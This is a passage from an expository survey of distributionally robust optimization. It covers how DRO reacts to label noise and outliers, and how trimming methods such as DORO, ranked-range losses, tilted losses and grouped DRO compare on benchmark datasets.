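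In the skin collection, a classifier that misclassified all 239 dermatofibromas and nothing else would have the same worst-case error rate as one that misclassified only 239 moles. Using this measure to choose, say, the strength of regularization would lead to the same choice as using the ordinary error rate.

Training needs a smoother loss than the 0-1 loss, and another theorem by Hu and colleagues covers common surrogates such as the logistic, hinge and cross-entropy losses. These losses are classification-calibrated, meaning that if the model can be any function, minimising the expected loss yields the Bayes classifier, which predicts the most probable label for every input. The theorem states that f-divergence DRO with such a loss also yields the Bayes classifier of the training distribution, at least on all inputs to which the worst-case distribution gives weight. At least one DRO solution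 always agrees with the Bayes classifier everywhere.

An unrestricted model can choose its prediction for each input separately. It can do better on a hard input without doing worse on an easy one, so reweighting the inputs doesn't force it to change any decision. A linear model has to do worse on some inputs to do better on others, so the weights affect its decisions. The theorem assumes an unrestricted model and knowledge of the full distribution, not just a sample, and Hu and colleagues acknowledge that these assumptions are strong.

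They trained linear models with the cross-entropy loss on eight datasets, using a KL budget of 0.5 and 50 random train/test splits. They measured both the ordinary error rate and the worst error rate an adversary could cause by changing the class proportions without picking out individual examples.

| Dataset | Ordinary error, ERM | Ordinary error, DRO | Error after class shift, ERM | Error after class shift, DRO |
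|---|---|---|---|---|
| blood | 22.4% | 26.7% | 62.3% | 53.5% |
| adult | 15.3% | 15.4% | 30.4% | 30.4% |
| fourclass | 24.0% | 25.7% | 36.9% | 38.0% |
| phishing | 6.1% | 6.4% | 7.6% | 8.2% |
| 20newsgroups | 28.9% | 30.6% | 44.1% | 45.0% |
| satimage | 25.2% | 30.8% | 39.5% | 47.9% |
| letter | 14.3% | 15.2% | 36.6% | 34.7% |
| MNIST | 10.0% | 11.5% | 14.4% | 15.9% |

ERM had the lower ordinary error, as expected, but DRO also had the higher error after a class shift on five of the eight datasets, and was clearly better only on blood and letter. When the shift was among subcategories within the classes, DRO did worse on all four datasets tested. The optimisation had worked, since DRO had the lowest worst-case loss when measured with cross-entropy, the loss used in training, but that advantage didn't carry over to the error rate.

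Hu and colleagues suggest that excessive sensitivity to outliers "may be" the reason, as one would expect if DRO acts like ERM with a steeper loss. They did not test this by removing or adding outliers. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the cause seems more likely to be correctly labeled digits that a linear model can't fit. The linear model got a tenth of the digits wrong, and far fewer than a tenth of the labels are wrong, so most of the digits with high losses must be correctly labeled. Giving them more weight moves the boundary away from digits that the model could have got right.

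### Low-confidence predictions

A classifier can choose the right label and still be badly underconfident. Suppose that a fraction $p$ of the examples with a certain input have label A and the rest have label B. Under ERM with cross-entropy, an unrestricted model gives A a probability of $p$. With a KL adversary at a fixed temperature $\gamma$, the model minimises the average of $e^{\ell/\gamma}$ instead, and setting the derivative to zero gives a different probability $q$:

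$$\frac{q}{1-q}=\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{\gamma/(1+\gamma)}.$$

If $p$ is 0.9, the model gives A a probability of 0.75 at temperature 1 and 0.55 at temperature 0.1. As the temperature falls towards zero, the probability falls towards one half. A always remains the more likely label, as the surrogate-loss theorem requires. But the adversary gives more weight to the examples labeled B, which have the higher loss, and this shifts the model's prediction towards B.

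The calculation is the same whether the B examples are annotation errors or true outcomes. If every example with that input had label A, $p$ would be 1 and the model would remain fully confident at any temperature. The model therefore loses confidence only when there is some randomness in the labels and the adversary is powerful, and increasing either lowers its confidence further.

Liu, Wu and colleagues, in *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Data Geometry*, attribute over-pessimism to ambiguity sets so large that they include distributions that could never occur in practice. Chi-squared divergence does not account for how dissimilar two examples are when weight moves between them, so the adversary can concentrate weight on a few isolated noisy examples. A Wasserstein adversary can create new examples, which may be too noisy for any model to predict with confidence. In slides on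 the same work, Liu and colleagues say that the model will predict with low confidence if the set is overwhelmingly large.

Two years later, *Geometry-Calibrated DRO* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) put the emphasis on noise, calling excessive focus on noisy samples "a probable root cause" of over-pessimism. It associates over-pessimism with low confidence, poor parameter estimates and poor generalization. The paper's method is for regression, which is more exposed to noise than classification, so noise may be only a minor cause elsewhere.

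An ambiguity set can also be too large when the data contain no noisy examples. Tsang and Shehadeh (2024), in *On the Trade-Off Between Distributional Belief and Ambiguity*, point out that under many popular sets, the worst-case distribution puts all its probability on a few points, even if the true distribution is continuous. In Scarf's inventory problem, the worst-case demand takes only two values, so a buyer who prepares for it is guarding against a pattern that is unlikely to occur. Tsang and Shehadeh also note that researchers have no agreed definition of conservatism. Some judge it by the size of the ambiguity set and others by the optimal value of the worst-case problem. The root cause is therefore hard to identify, since what causes one kind of conservatism need not cause another.

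Lower confidence can be an improvement, because ordinary training often produces overconfident networks. In *Unification and Optimization of Robust Supervised Learning*, Hanselle, Margraf and colleagues (2026) trained an 18-layer image network on CIFAR-10 and tested it on blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted images. With settings chosen on clean validation data, KL reweighting reduced the calibration error (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) from 0.159 to 0.142, while the error rate rose from 25.1 to 26.0 percent. They also trained a model on comparisons about helpfulness to predict which of two chatbot replies people would prefer, and tested it on comparisons about harmlessness. The error rate was 49.0 percent with ERM and 49.2 percent with KL reweighting. Their framework allows the reweighting to favour low losses as well as high ones, so these experiments don't test DRO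 alone, but the effect on error rates was small in both.

### Networks that fit every training example

A large network can often fit its entire training set, including the wrong labels. If every loss is zero, so is every weighted average of the losses, and the model is optimal for both ERM and DRO.

Sagawa and colleagues (2019) studied this in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* using group DRO, in which the adversary chooses among predefined groups rather than single examples. They used three datasets, each with a misleading pattern. In Waterbirds, most waterbirds appear against water, and only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures show one on land. In CelebA, a collection of celebrity faces, the task is to recognise blond hair, and only 1,387 of 162,770 pictures show blond men. In MultiNLI, the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts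 it or does neither, and contradictions often contain words such as "never". Sagawa and colleagues trained networks with each method and measured test accuracy on the group where it was lowest.

| Training | Waterbirds, ERM | Waterbirds, DRO | CelebA, ERM | CelebA, DRO | MultiNLI, ERM | MultiNLI, DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 60.0% | 76.9% | 41.1% | 41.1% | 65.7% | 66.4% |
| Strong penalty on large parameters | 21.3% | 84.6% | 37.8% | 86.7% | – | – |
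| Early stopping | 6.7% | 86.0% | 25.0% | 88.3% | 66.0% | 77.7% |

With standard training, the networks fitted at least 99 percent of the training examples in every group, and DRO made almost no difference on CelebA and MultiNLI. A strong penalty or early stopping kept the networks from fitting all the training examples, and DRO then did far better on the worst group, though average accuracy fell by up to about three points. On MultiNLI, a stronger penalty didn't help. Part of the gap arose because ERM got worse on the worst group in Waterbirds and CelebA. In the table, DRO's best worst-group accuracy is higher than ERM's best by 26 points on Waterbirds, 47 on CelebA and 12 on MultiNLI.

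Zhai, Dan and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding Why Generalized Reweighting Does Not Improve Over ERM*, prove a version of this for any method that repeatedly reweights the training examples. Their simplest case is linear regression with more parameters than examples. With squared error, a gradient step of size $s$ changes the parameters by

$$\theta_{t+1}-\theta_t=-s\sum_i w_i\,x_i\,(\theta_t^\top x_i-y_i).$$

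Each step is a combination of the training inputs $x_i$, whatever the weights, so the parameters can move only within the span of those inputs. If the inputs are linearly independent, exactly one point that training can reach from a given start fits all the targets, so every method that brings the training loss to zero from that start ends there. Zhai, Dan and colleagues checked this with six MNIST images, five zeros and a one. ERM, group DRO and fixed weights that balanced the two digits all reached the same parameters.

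For very wide neural networks trained with squared error, reweighting and ERM give nearly identical predictions, provided that each example's weight converges to a positive value. CVaR doesn't obviously meet this condition, because it gives most examples zero weight at each step. For linear classifiers trained with the logistic loss, the parameters grow without limit, but the decision boundary approaches the one with the largest margin to the nearest examples, regardless of the weights. Mild regularization doesn't change these results much. For wide networks trained with squared error, if the training loss still falls below some small value $\varepsilon$, the predictions differ from those of unregularized ERM by order $\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. This is consistent with the finding that DRO needed a penalty strong enough to reduce training accuracy.

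These theorems assume linear or very wide models trained for a very long time, and real networks don't always behave as the theorems predict. On Waterbirds, DRO was 17 points better than ERM on the worst group even though both had fitted all the training data.

The results on networks that fit their training data weaken the case for blaming outliers every time DRO fails to improve on ERM. Once a network has memorised a wrong label, its loss on that example is low, so the adversary does not upweight it. The CelebA networks classified nearly every blond man in the training set correctly but got most new ones wrong. Cleaning the labels would not necessarily help, because the networks generalize poorly from a small group. Outliers are a better explanation when DRO does *worse* than ERM, as on COMPAS, where some losses probably stay high throughout training.

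Remedies for memorisation, such as early stopping, can make the training objective sensitive to outliers again. The early-stopped DRO network for Waterbirds still misclassified a fifth of its training examples. If some of those were mislabelled, an adversary that can reweight individual examples would give them extra weight, but the group adversary could do so only by raising the weight of their whole group.

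## Can extreme examples be trimmed without losing the minority?

Suppose a company retrains a speech recogniser on recordings from its current users. Speakers with a minority accent get worse results, so more of them leave, and the next training set contains fewer of them. Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues (2018), in *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization*, showed that ERM can amplify a small disadvantage in this way. They proposed chi-squared DRO as a remedy because it works without group labels. To test it, they had 1,000 online workers type tweets in African-American or Standard American English using an autocomplete system. In a simulation based on the workers' answers, DRO raised the minority's median satisfaction from 3.7 to 4.0 on a five-point scale, and the share who would keep using the system from 0.7 to 0.85. The majority's satisfaction and retention fell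 slightly.

Someone who tampers with the training data can easily create a high-loss group that resembles a minority, and DRO will then protect that group. Hashimoto and colleagues ended their paper with the open question of whether any algorithm could be fair to unknown groups and also robust to outliers. Three years later, in *DORO*, Zhai and colleagues answered that one could.

### Trimming before reweighting

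DORO stands for Distributional and Outlier Robust Optimization. It drops the highest losses and then applies DRO to the rest. The user chooses the fraction to drop, which is also written $\epsilon$ because it is a guess at the contamination level. Each update has four steps:

1. Draw a batch of $n$ training examples and compute their losses.
2. Sort the losses and drop the highest $\epsilon n$, rounded down.
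3. Find the threshold $\eta$ that solves the DRO problem on the remaining examples. For CVaR, a fraction $\alpha$ of the remaining losses lie above it.
4. Hold $\eta$ fixed and take one gradient step on the model's parameters.

On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, CVaR-DORO worked best with batches of 400, $\epsilon=0.005$ and $\alpha=0.2$. With these settings, it drops the two highest losses in each batch and averages roughly the next 80, so the other 318 or so images don't affect that step. An image dropped in one epoch stays in the training set and can count in the next. The number of images to drop is rounded down, so with batches of 128, any $\epsilon$ below about 0.008 drops nothing.

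The objective behind these steps is

$$\mathcal{R}_{\epsilon}(\theta)=\inf_{P'}\;\Big\{\max_{Q:\,D_f(Q\|P')\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;x,y)]\;:\;P_{\text{train}}=(1-\epsilon)P'+\epsilon\tilde P'\Big\},$$

where $\tilde P'$ can be any distribution. Each $P'$ is a candidate for the clean distribution, and the inner maximum guards against shift away from it. The infimum picks the candidate with the lowest worst-case loss, which is what remains after dropping the fraction $\epsilon$ of the data with the highest losses. DORO therefore puts the optimistic minimum of robust statistics around the pessimistic maximum of DRO.

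### How much to trim

Of the 100 training examples, 90 are easy examples with a loss of 0.1, 8 are minority examples with a loss of 1, and 2 are mislabeled examples with a loss of 5. Under CVaR with $\alpha=0.1$, trimming changes each group's share of the weight as follows.

| Trimmed | 90 easy | 8 minority | 2 mislabeled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 80% | 20% |
| 1% | 9.1% | 80.8% | 10.1% |
| 2% | 18.4% | 81.6% | 0% |
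| 5% | 47.4% | 52.6% | 0% |
| 10% | 100% | 0% | 0% |

Trimming 2 percent removes exactly the two errors. Trimming 5 percent also removes three minority examples. The other five still have far more weight than the minority had under ERM, but in a real dataset the three removed would be the ones the model fits worst. Trimming 10 percent removes the whole minority, and CVaR then protects only the worst-fitted part of the majority.

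This example favours trimming because both errors have higher losses than any minority example. If the losses were reversed, with 5 for the minority and 1 for the errors, trimming 2 percent would remove two minority examples and no errors. Removing both errors would require trimming the full 10 percent. Plausible wrong labels, such as a melanoma recorded as a similar-looking mole, can easily have lower losses than the minority examples.

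We need information beyond the losses to tell which case we are in. People could check the labels of the examples that the algorithm would drop. On CelebA, 0.5 percent of the training set is 814 pictures, few enough to check by hand. With group labels on a small validation set, we could also try several values of $\epsilon$ and keep the one that works best for the worst-off group. Knowledge about the inputs also helps if members of a minority resemble one another and errors are scattered at random.

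### The same data with two explanations

Zhai and colleagues prove how close DORO comes to the best model on the clean distribution $P$. Let $\hat\theta$ minimise the DORO objective with CVaR, and suppose that the loss has a bounded moment of order $2k$ on clean data, with $\sigma_{2k}=\mathbb{E}_P[\ell(\hat\theta;x,y)^{2k}]^{1/(2k)}$. Then

$$\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\hat\theta;P)-\inf_\theta\mathrm{CVaR}_\alpha(\theta;P)\;\le\;\frac{C}{\alpha}\,\sigma_{2k}\,\epsilon^{\,1-\frac{1}{2k}}$$

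for a constant $C$ of at most 4. Lighter tails give a better rate. At $\epsilon=0.01$, the last factor is 0.1 if only the second moment is bounded ($k=1$), and approaches 0.01 if all moments are. For chi-squared DRO the exponent is $\tfrac12-\tfrac{1}{2k}$, so the factor can't fall below 0.1. The bound holds for any $\epsilon$ at or above the true contamination level, though it loosens as $\epsilon$ grows.

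They also prove that no other method can achieve a better rate. The proof uses a dataset that can be explained in two ways. For example, suppose we must choose between model A, which has a loss of 0 on 98 percent of the training data and 5 on the rest, and model B, which has a loss of 0.5 on all of it.

If the 2 percent are a rare but genuine group, the training distribution is clean. With $\alpha=0.1$, the CVaR of model A is $5\cdot0.02/0.1=1$, so B is better by 0.5. If the 2 percent are outliers, the clean distribution is the other 98 percent, where the CVaR of A is 0 and A is better by 0.5. The training data are identical in both cases, so whichever model a learner picks will be 0.5 worse than the other in one of them, and collecting more data of the same kind doesn't help. CVaR selects B, and CVaR-DORO with $\epsilon=0.02$ selects A. Replacing the 5 with the largest loss that the moment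 condition allows, $\sigma_{2k}\epsilon^{-1/(2k)}$, gives the general rate.

The matching bounds therefore mean that DORO's worst-case error has the best possible dependence on $\epsilon$. They don't show that DORO can tell a minority from errors in the data, and part of its worst-case error comes from cases where no method could.

A further theorem concerns the groups directly. If $\mathcal{R}_{\max}$ is the highest average loss of any group on clean data, $\alpha$ is the size of the smallest group and $\sigma^2$ bounds the second moment of the loss, then

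$$\mathcal{R}_{\max}(\theta)\le\max\left\{3\,\mathcal{R}_{\epsilon}(\theta),\;\frac{3\sigma}{\alpha}\sqrt{\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}}\right\}.$$

This guarantee is weaker than it looks. For any model, a group that makes up at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the data has an average loss of at most $\sigma/\sqrt\alpha$, because otherwise its squared losses would push the overall second moment above $\sigma^2$. The theorem improves on this bound only if the outlier fraction $\epsilon$ is below roughly $\alpha/9$. The smallest group in CelebA, blond men, makes up 0.85 percent of the training data, so the guarantee is informative only if fewer than about one image in a thousand is an outlier.

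### Results on three datasets

Zhai and colleagues tested DORO on COMPAS, CelebA and CivilComments-Wilds, a set of online comments that people labeled as toxic or not. They defined four overlapping groups by race and sex on COMPAS, and 16 groups on each of the other two datasets by combining the label with each of eight features, such as the sex of the person in a picture or a mention of religion in a comment. The table gives the test accuracy on the worst group, with 95 percent confidence intervals for the mean over ten runs (five for CivilComments).

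| Method | COMPAS | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8 ± 0.2% | 53.9 ± 2.0% | 64.6 ± 2.5% |
| CVaR | 68.2 ± 0.3% | 66.4 ± 2.3% | 63.9 ± 4.4% |
| CVaR-DORO | 69.1 ± 0.1% | 72.2 ± 3.1% | 68.0 ± 2.1% |
| Chi-squared DRO | 67.3 ± 0.6% | 67.8 ± 3.2% | 65.6 ± 1.5% |
| Chi-squared DORO | 69.2 ± 0.1% | 68.3 ± 1.8% | 67.2 ± 2.5% |

Trimming produced its clearest gain for CVaR on CelebA, where it raised worst-group accuracy by about six points and average accuracy by ten, from 82.8 to 92.9 percent. On CivilComments, CVaR gained four points, but the intervals overlap. On COMPAS, both DRO methods gained one to two points, which put them 0.3 to 0.4 points ahead of ERM. For chi-squared DRO on CelebA, trimming raised worst-group accuracy by only 0.6 points, well within the noise, and average accuracy fell from 83.9 to 82.2 percent, so the paper's statement that DORO "consistently" improves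 both measures isn't quite right.

Trimming also made training more stable. On CelebA, it reduced the standard deviation of CVaR's average accuracy across epochs from 11.5 points to 4.0. The standard deviation of worst-group accuracy fell from 21.5 points to 16.8, still above the 8.6 for ERM.

With swings that large, the results depend heavily on which epoch's model one keeps. Zhai and colleagues used group labels to choose the model with the highest worst-group accuracy on validation data. They also reported results on CelebA without such labels.

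| How the model was chosen | ERM | CVaR-DORO |
|---|---|---|
| Highest worst-group accuracy (needs group labels) | 53.9% | 72.2% |
| Highest average accuracy | 45.8% | 45.4% |
| Lowest CVaR | 44.8% | 39.8% |
| Lowest CVaR-DORO objective | 44.5% | 41.3% |

When models were selected without group labels, ERM did at least as well as every DRO and DORO method under all three selection rules. Zhai and colleagues attribute this to the rules rather than the training, and call model selection an open problem. Part of the difficulty follows from the theorem that worst-case error rates rank classifiers in the same order as ordinary error rates. Accuracy on the worst fraction of the validation set therefore doesn't help choose between models once their average accuracy is known. Hashimoto's question was about groups that nobody has identified. DORO can train without knowing those groups, but these results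 give no reason to prefer it to ERM unless someone can identify them when selecting a model.

Worst-group accuracy also depends on $\epsilon$. With $\alpha=0.2$ on CelebA, it rose and then fell as $\epsilon$ increased, peaking at 0.005 for both versions of DORO. From this, Zhai and colleagues conjecture that about 0.5 percent of CelebA is noise. But the peak only shows where dropping more examples starts to do more harm than good. A batch of 400 contains on average 3.4 blond men. The algorithm drops two images per batch at $\epsilon=0.005$ and four at 0.01, enough to remove most of the blond men if they had the highest losses. Accuracy on that group could therefore start to fall at about this point whatever the noise level. On COMPAS the best $\epsilon$ was 0.2. By the same reasoning, a fifth of that dataset would be noise, but much of that fifth is probably just hard to predict.

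The best $\alpha$ was also far above the theoretically recommended value. In a comparison on CelebA with $\epsilon=0.01$, DORO did best at $\alpha=0.25$, about 30 times the smallest group's share of the data. One likely reason is that the recommended value would leave only three or four images per batch to train on.

### When trimming keeps the outliers

Trimming by loss also fails if the outliers have low losses. Li and colleagues, who study contaminated DRO, give a counterexample in which DORO drops clean points and keeps the outliers. The task is to estimate the mean of a set of points, with squared distance as the loss. They set $\alpha=1$, which turns CVaR into a plain average and DORO into simple trimming.

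Suppose the clean points come from a standard normal distribution in 10,000 dimensions, so nearly all of them lie about 100 units from the true mean. Let 10 percent of the data be outliers, all at one spot that is also 100 units from the true mean. The average of all the data then lies 10 units from the true mean, in the direction of the outliers. The outliers are 90 units from this average, while the clean points are about 100.5 units from it. Dropping the 10 percent of points with the highest losses therefore removes only clean points, and the next estimate is slightly worse, at about 11 units from the true mean.

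Li and colleagues conclude that the algorithm is a heuristic that isn't guaranteed to minimize its own objective. Minimizing it wouldn't help in this case, because the outliers lie so close together that keeping them gives a lower average squared distance (below 9,900) than keeping all the clean points (10,000). The upper bound on DORO's error still holds, but it grows with the size of the clean losses, which are very large here. Classical robust statistics makes assumptions about the data instead of the losses, and its best estimators have an error that doesn't grow with the number of dimensions. Li and colleagues' own method builds on those estimators and uses a Wasserstein adversary.

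Similarly, if many labels are wrong in the same way, a model may learn the error as a pattern, and those examples will then have low losses.

Shen and Sanghavi (2018), in *Learning with Bad Training Data via Iterative Trimmed Loss Minimization*, tested both scattered and systematic errors. Their method, which inspired DORO's algorithm, trims without any DRO step. It trains a model on all the data, selects a fixed fraction of examples with the lowest losses, trains again on those, and repeats. Every round selects from the full dataset, so a dropped example can come back. The method relies on the observation that networks fit clean examples earlier than bad ones, so on CIFAR-10 Shen and Sanghavi stopped training early in the first four of eight rounds.

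| CIFAR-10 labels | All data | Iterative trimming | Clean data only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% wrong at random | 86.1% | 90.3% | 91.7% |
| 50% wrong at random | 64.7% | 82.5% | 89.3% |
| 70% wrong at random | 49.6% | 64.7% | 85.8% |
| 10% wrong, systematic | 86.6% | 90.0% | 91.7% |
| 40% wrong, systematic | 62.0% | 81.0% | 90.1% |

In the systematic case, all the errors in a class had the same wrong label. Trimming recovered much of the lost accuracy in every setting, but 40 percent systematic errors did slightly more damage than 50 percent random ones. Shen and Sanghavi knew the true share of clean labels and kept a share of the examples five percentage points below it. Trimming more can be worse than not trimming at all. On a small subset of MNIST with only 30 percent of labels correct, training on everything gave 80.9 percent accuracy. Keeping five points less than the clean share raised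 accuracy to 84.5 percent, but keeping 15 points less lowered it to 68.0 percent.

These are average accuracies on datasets without a designated minority, so they can't show what trimming does to one. One of the paper's theorems is more informative. It considers data that mix several groups, each with its own linear relationship between input and output. If the method keeps a smaller share of the data than one of the groups makes up, and starts close enough to that group's relationship, it converges towards that relationship and stops fitting the others. This is ideal if the other groups are errors, but not if they are minorities that the model should also fit.

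Shen and Sanghavi trained an image generator on data that were 80 percent handwritten digits and 20 percent pictures of clothing. After five rounds of trimming, the generator produced only digits. This counted as a success because they had decided beforehand that the clothing was the contamination. The trimming procedure used only the losses and the fraction of examples to keep.

They also tried trimming against backdoor attacks, in which an attacker plants a few training images with a small mark and a wrong label, so that the network later gives that label to any marked image. The planted images made up 5 percent of the target class. After ordinary training, the networks gave the attacker's label to between 96 and 98 percent of marked test images. After trimming, they did so for at most 1.3 percent, and accuracy on normal images barely changed. The planted images are a small group with a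 shared feature and high early losses, the kind of group Hashimoto had in mind. Trimming removes them because of those losses, and would probably also remove a genuine minority with similar losses.

### Other ways to discount the tail

Hu, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning by Minimizing the Sum of Ranked Range*, had proposed almost the same objective as DORO a year earlier. They rank the losses from highest to lowest, skip the top $m$, and average those from rank $m+1$ to rank $k$:

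$$\frac{1}{k-m}\sum_{i=m+1}^{k}\ell_{[i]}.$$

With $m=\epsilon n$ and $k-m=\alpha(1-\epsilon)n$, this is exactly CVaR-DORO on the whole training set. The two methods differ in how they search for the minimum. The sum over a ranked range equals the sum of the top $k$ losses minus the sum of the top $m$. Both sums are convex if the loss is, and each corresponds to a CVaR, as noted in the survey *Rank-based Decomposable Losses in Machine Learning* (2022). The ranked-range algorithm replaces the subtracted sum with its tangent at the current parameters, minimises the resulting convex function, and repeats. The objective never rises between rounds, but the algorithm may not reach the global minimum.

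For fixed thresholds, an example contributes nothing to the ranked range if its loss is below the lower threshold, an amount that grows with its loss between the two thresholds, and a constant amount above the upper one. CVaR steepens the loss above a threshold, and the ranked range makes it flat again for the most extreme examples, so they do not influence the model. Hu, Wang and colleagues write that their objective can completely eliminate the influence of outliers if the proportion of outliers is known, but this is true only if the outliers also have the highest losses.

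Tilted losses change the weights more gradually. Li, Beirami and colleagues (2020), in *Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization*, replace the average loss with

$$\frac1t\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{t\ell_i}\Big).$$

For positive $t$, the tilted objective is KL-penalised DRO with temperature $1/t$. For negative $t$, the weights, which are proportional to $e^{t\ell_i}$, fall as the loss rises. In the 100-example case, a tilt of $-1$ reduces the mislabeled examples' share of the weight from 2 to 0.02 percent, but it also reduces the minority's share from 8 to 3.5 percent. The favourable weighting that Jiang and Xie studied would similarly leave the mislabeled examples with 0.3 percent of the weight and the minority with 2.7 percent.

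A weighting that only falls as the loss rises gives less weight to a poorly fitted minority, and one that only rises gives more weight to errors. DORO and the ranked range avoid this because their weights rise and then drop to zero. Li, Beirami and colleagues say that tilting can address outliers and fairness at the same time, but a single tilt can't do so when both the errors and the minority have above-average losses. That would take at least two tilts, such as a negative one within each group and a positive one across groups, which requires group labels.

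Later work on tilting has mostly treated the two directions separately. *Generalization and Robustness of the Tilted Empirical Risk* (2024) proves error bounds for negative tilts that hold even when the loss is unbounded. *Benefits of Online Tilted Empirical Risk Minimization* (Yıldırım, Demir and Doğan, 2025) adapts the method to data that arrive one example at a time. With a single example, the logarithm cancels the exponential and removes the tilt, so the online version omits the logarithm. In the experiments, a negative tilt suppressed outliers, and a positive tilt increased a detector's recall with little loss of precision.

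Others have added a trimming step to different forms of DRO. *Data-Driven DRO and Economic Decision Theory* (2024) describes a smooth form of DRO that averages over plausible distributions instead of taking the worst one, but still tends to overemphasise outliers. It adds an "optimistic" layer that filters out the worst-fitted fraction of the data, and proves a convergence result that holds if filtering removes the outliers' destabilising effect as the sample grows. *Distributionally Robust Survival Models under Subpopulation Shift and Outlier Contamination* (2026) addresses subpopulation shift and outliers together in models that predict how long patients will survive or machines will last, again without group labels.

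Stronger computational guarantees are possible if the groups are known. In *Robust Learning of a Group DRO Neuron*, Cao, Li and Diakonikolas (2026) assume that the learner can sample from each group separately, and they allow arbitrary errors in the labels. For a single neuron with squared error, their algorithm efficiently finds parameters whose worst-case loss over the groups is within a constant factor of the best possible. However, that best possible loss is measured on the noisy labels. If one group's labels are so bad that no neuron fits them, it is high, and the guarantee is weak for the other groups.

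## Can the adversary be restricted instead of the data trimmed?

In f-divergence DRO, the adversary can raise the weight of a single mislabeled example without also raising the weights of similar examples. Hu and colleagues attribute their negative theorems about classification to this freedom. One can keep all the examples, including suspicious ones, and limit what the adversary may do with them. Researchers have tried giving every example in a group the same weight, allowing weight to move only between similar examples, and counting only the part of the loss that a better model could remove.

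### One weight per group

Hu and colleagues ask the user to sort the training data into groups, for instance by class, by subcategory, or by the time and place of collection. They assume that the sizes of the groups may change after training, but that the examples within each group keep the same distribution. If group $s$ has $n_s$ examples with an average loss of $\bar\ell_s$, the adversary chooses one factor $u_s\ge0$ per group:

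$$\max_{u}\;\frac1n\sum_s n_s u_s\bar\ell_s\quad\text{subject to}\quad\frac1n\sum_s n_s f(u_s)\le\rho,\qquad\frac1n\sum_s n_s u_s=1.$$

The earlier weight formulas still apply, with group averages in place of single losses. An error now gains weight only if its whole group does. In the 100-example case, a chi-squared adversary with a budget of 0.25 produces these shares:

| Weighting | 90 easy | 8 minority | 2 mislabeled |
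|---|---|---|---|
| Separate weight for each example | 74.9% | 13.7% | 11.3% |
| Group weights, errors in the majority group | 71.2% | 27.2% | 1.6% |
| Group weights, errors in the minority group | 68.8% | 25.0% | 6.2% |

Grouping roughly doubles the minority's share in both cases. Even when both errors are in the minority group, the correct examples there still outweigh them four to one.

The grouped worst case can also rank classifiers differently from the ordinary error rate. In the skin collection, a classifier that misclassifies only the 239 dermatofibromas has the same ordinary error rate as one that misclassifies only 239 moles. If the diagnoses are the groups and the budget is again 0.25, their worst-case error rates are 7.8 and 1.6 percent, respectively.

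Hu and colleagues included this grouped objective in their comparison on eight datasets, with classes as groups.

| Dataset | Ordinary error, ERM | Ordinary error, grouped DRO | Error after class shift, ERM | Error after class shift, grouped DRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| blood | 22.4% | 33.4% | 62.3% | 36.7% |
| adult | 15.3% | 18.7% | 30.4% | 19.1% |
| fourclass | 24.0% | 27.2% | 36.9% | 29.5% |
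| phishing | 6.1% | 6.0% | 7.6% | 6.5% |
| 20newsgroups | 28.9% | 34.7% | 44.1% | 40.0% |
| satimage | 25.2% | 32.2% | 39.5% | 39.6% |
| letter | 14.3% | 19.3% | 36.6% | 22.5% |
| MNIST | 10.0% | 12.7% | 14.4% | 13.8% |

On adult, the error after the shift fell by 11 points and the ordinary error rose by 3, which is worthwhile if class proportions are likely to change. On MNIST, the ordinary error rose by 2.7 points and the error after the shift fell by only 0.6. On satimage, the ordinary error rose by 7 points with no improvement after the shift. With subcategories as groups, grouped DRO had a lower error than ERM after the shift on all four datasets tested, by 3 to 12 points, but on letter the ordinary error nearly doubled, from 17.5 to 34.2 percent.

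These tests are favourable because Hu and colleagues evaluated on the same kind of shift they had trained for, with the same groups and budget, and added no label noise. The results therefore support grouping as a defence against a known shift, but they don't show how well it works when the data contain errors.

### Noise inside the groups

Averaging the loss over a group dilutes a few scattered errors but not a high error rate. In the 100-example case, 17 mislabeled examples among the 92 in the majority group would raise that group's average loss above the minority's, and the adversary would then upweight the majority.

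Piratla, Netrapalli and Sarawagi (2021), in *Focus on the Common Good*, demonstrated this with the simplest form of group DRO, which trains at each step only on the group with the highest loss. They generated two majority groups of 450 examples each and a minority group of 100, all with the same correct decision boundary, and flipped 20 percent of the labels in one majority group. Even a model with the correct boundary and noise rate has an expected loss of about 0.50 on that group, since $-0.2\log0.2-0.8\log0.8\approx0.50$. The loss on the clean groups can fall far below that, so the noisy group kept the highest loss and group DRO trained only on it.

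On clean test data, group DRO's highest group loss was 0.35, compared with 0.25 for Piratla and colleagues' alternative. Some of this gap may reflect lower confidence rather than wrong decisions, because the loss was cross-entropy and training on flipped labels makes a model's predictions less confident. But group DRO also made no use of 550 clean examples that could have helped it find the boundary. Its learned parameters varied about six times as much between runs as the alternative's.

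Piratla and colleagues' alternative to group DRO picks the group whose gradient step would most reduce the average loss over all groups. If $g_i$ is the gradient of group $i$'s loss, this is approximately the group $j$ with the largest $\sum_i g_i^\top g_j$. In one simulation, three groups of 499, 499 and 2 examples had boundaries 30 degrees apart. Group DRO split its weight between the two outer groups, so half of it went to two examples. Piratla and colleagues' method mostly used the middle group and reduced the worst loss from 0.77 to 0.59. All the labels were correct, so a group can be an unreliable guide simply because it is small. However, the method depends on groups having something in common, so a minority that needs a very different model from everyone else would receive little weight.

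When nobody has defined the groups, an algorithm has to find them, and errors can lead it to the wrong examples. Liu and colleagues' Just Train Twice (JTT), from 2021, trains a model, upweights the examples it got wrong, and trains again. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* (2023) compares JTT with an adversary that may use only simple weightings. This restriction helps because a group usually takes less information to specify than a set of random errors. Naming one of four groups, such as waterbirds on land, takes two bits, while listing 50 randomly mislabeled pictures among 5,000 takes about 400, so a limit on complexity can allow the group and exclude the list. On Waterbirds and CelebA, the two methods performed about equally well with the original labels. With random label noise added to both datasets, the restricted adversary had better worst-group accuracy. In a separate test on synthetic data,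 JTT mostly upweighted the noisy points and memorized them. Systematic errors would be harder to exclude, because a description such as "melanomas from one clinic" is short even if that clinic recorded most of them as moles.

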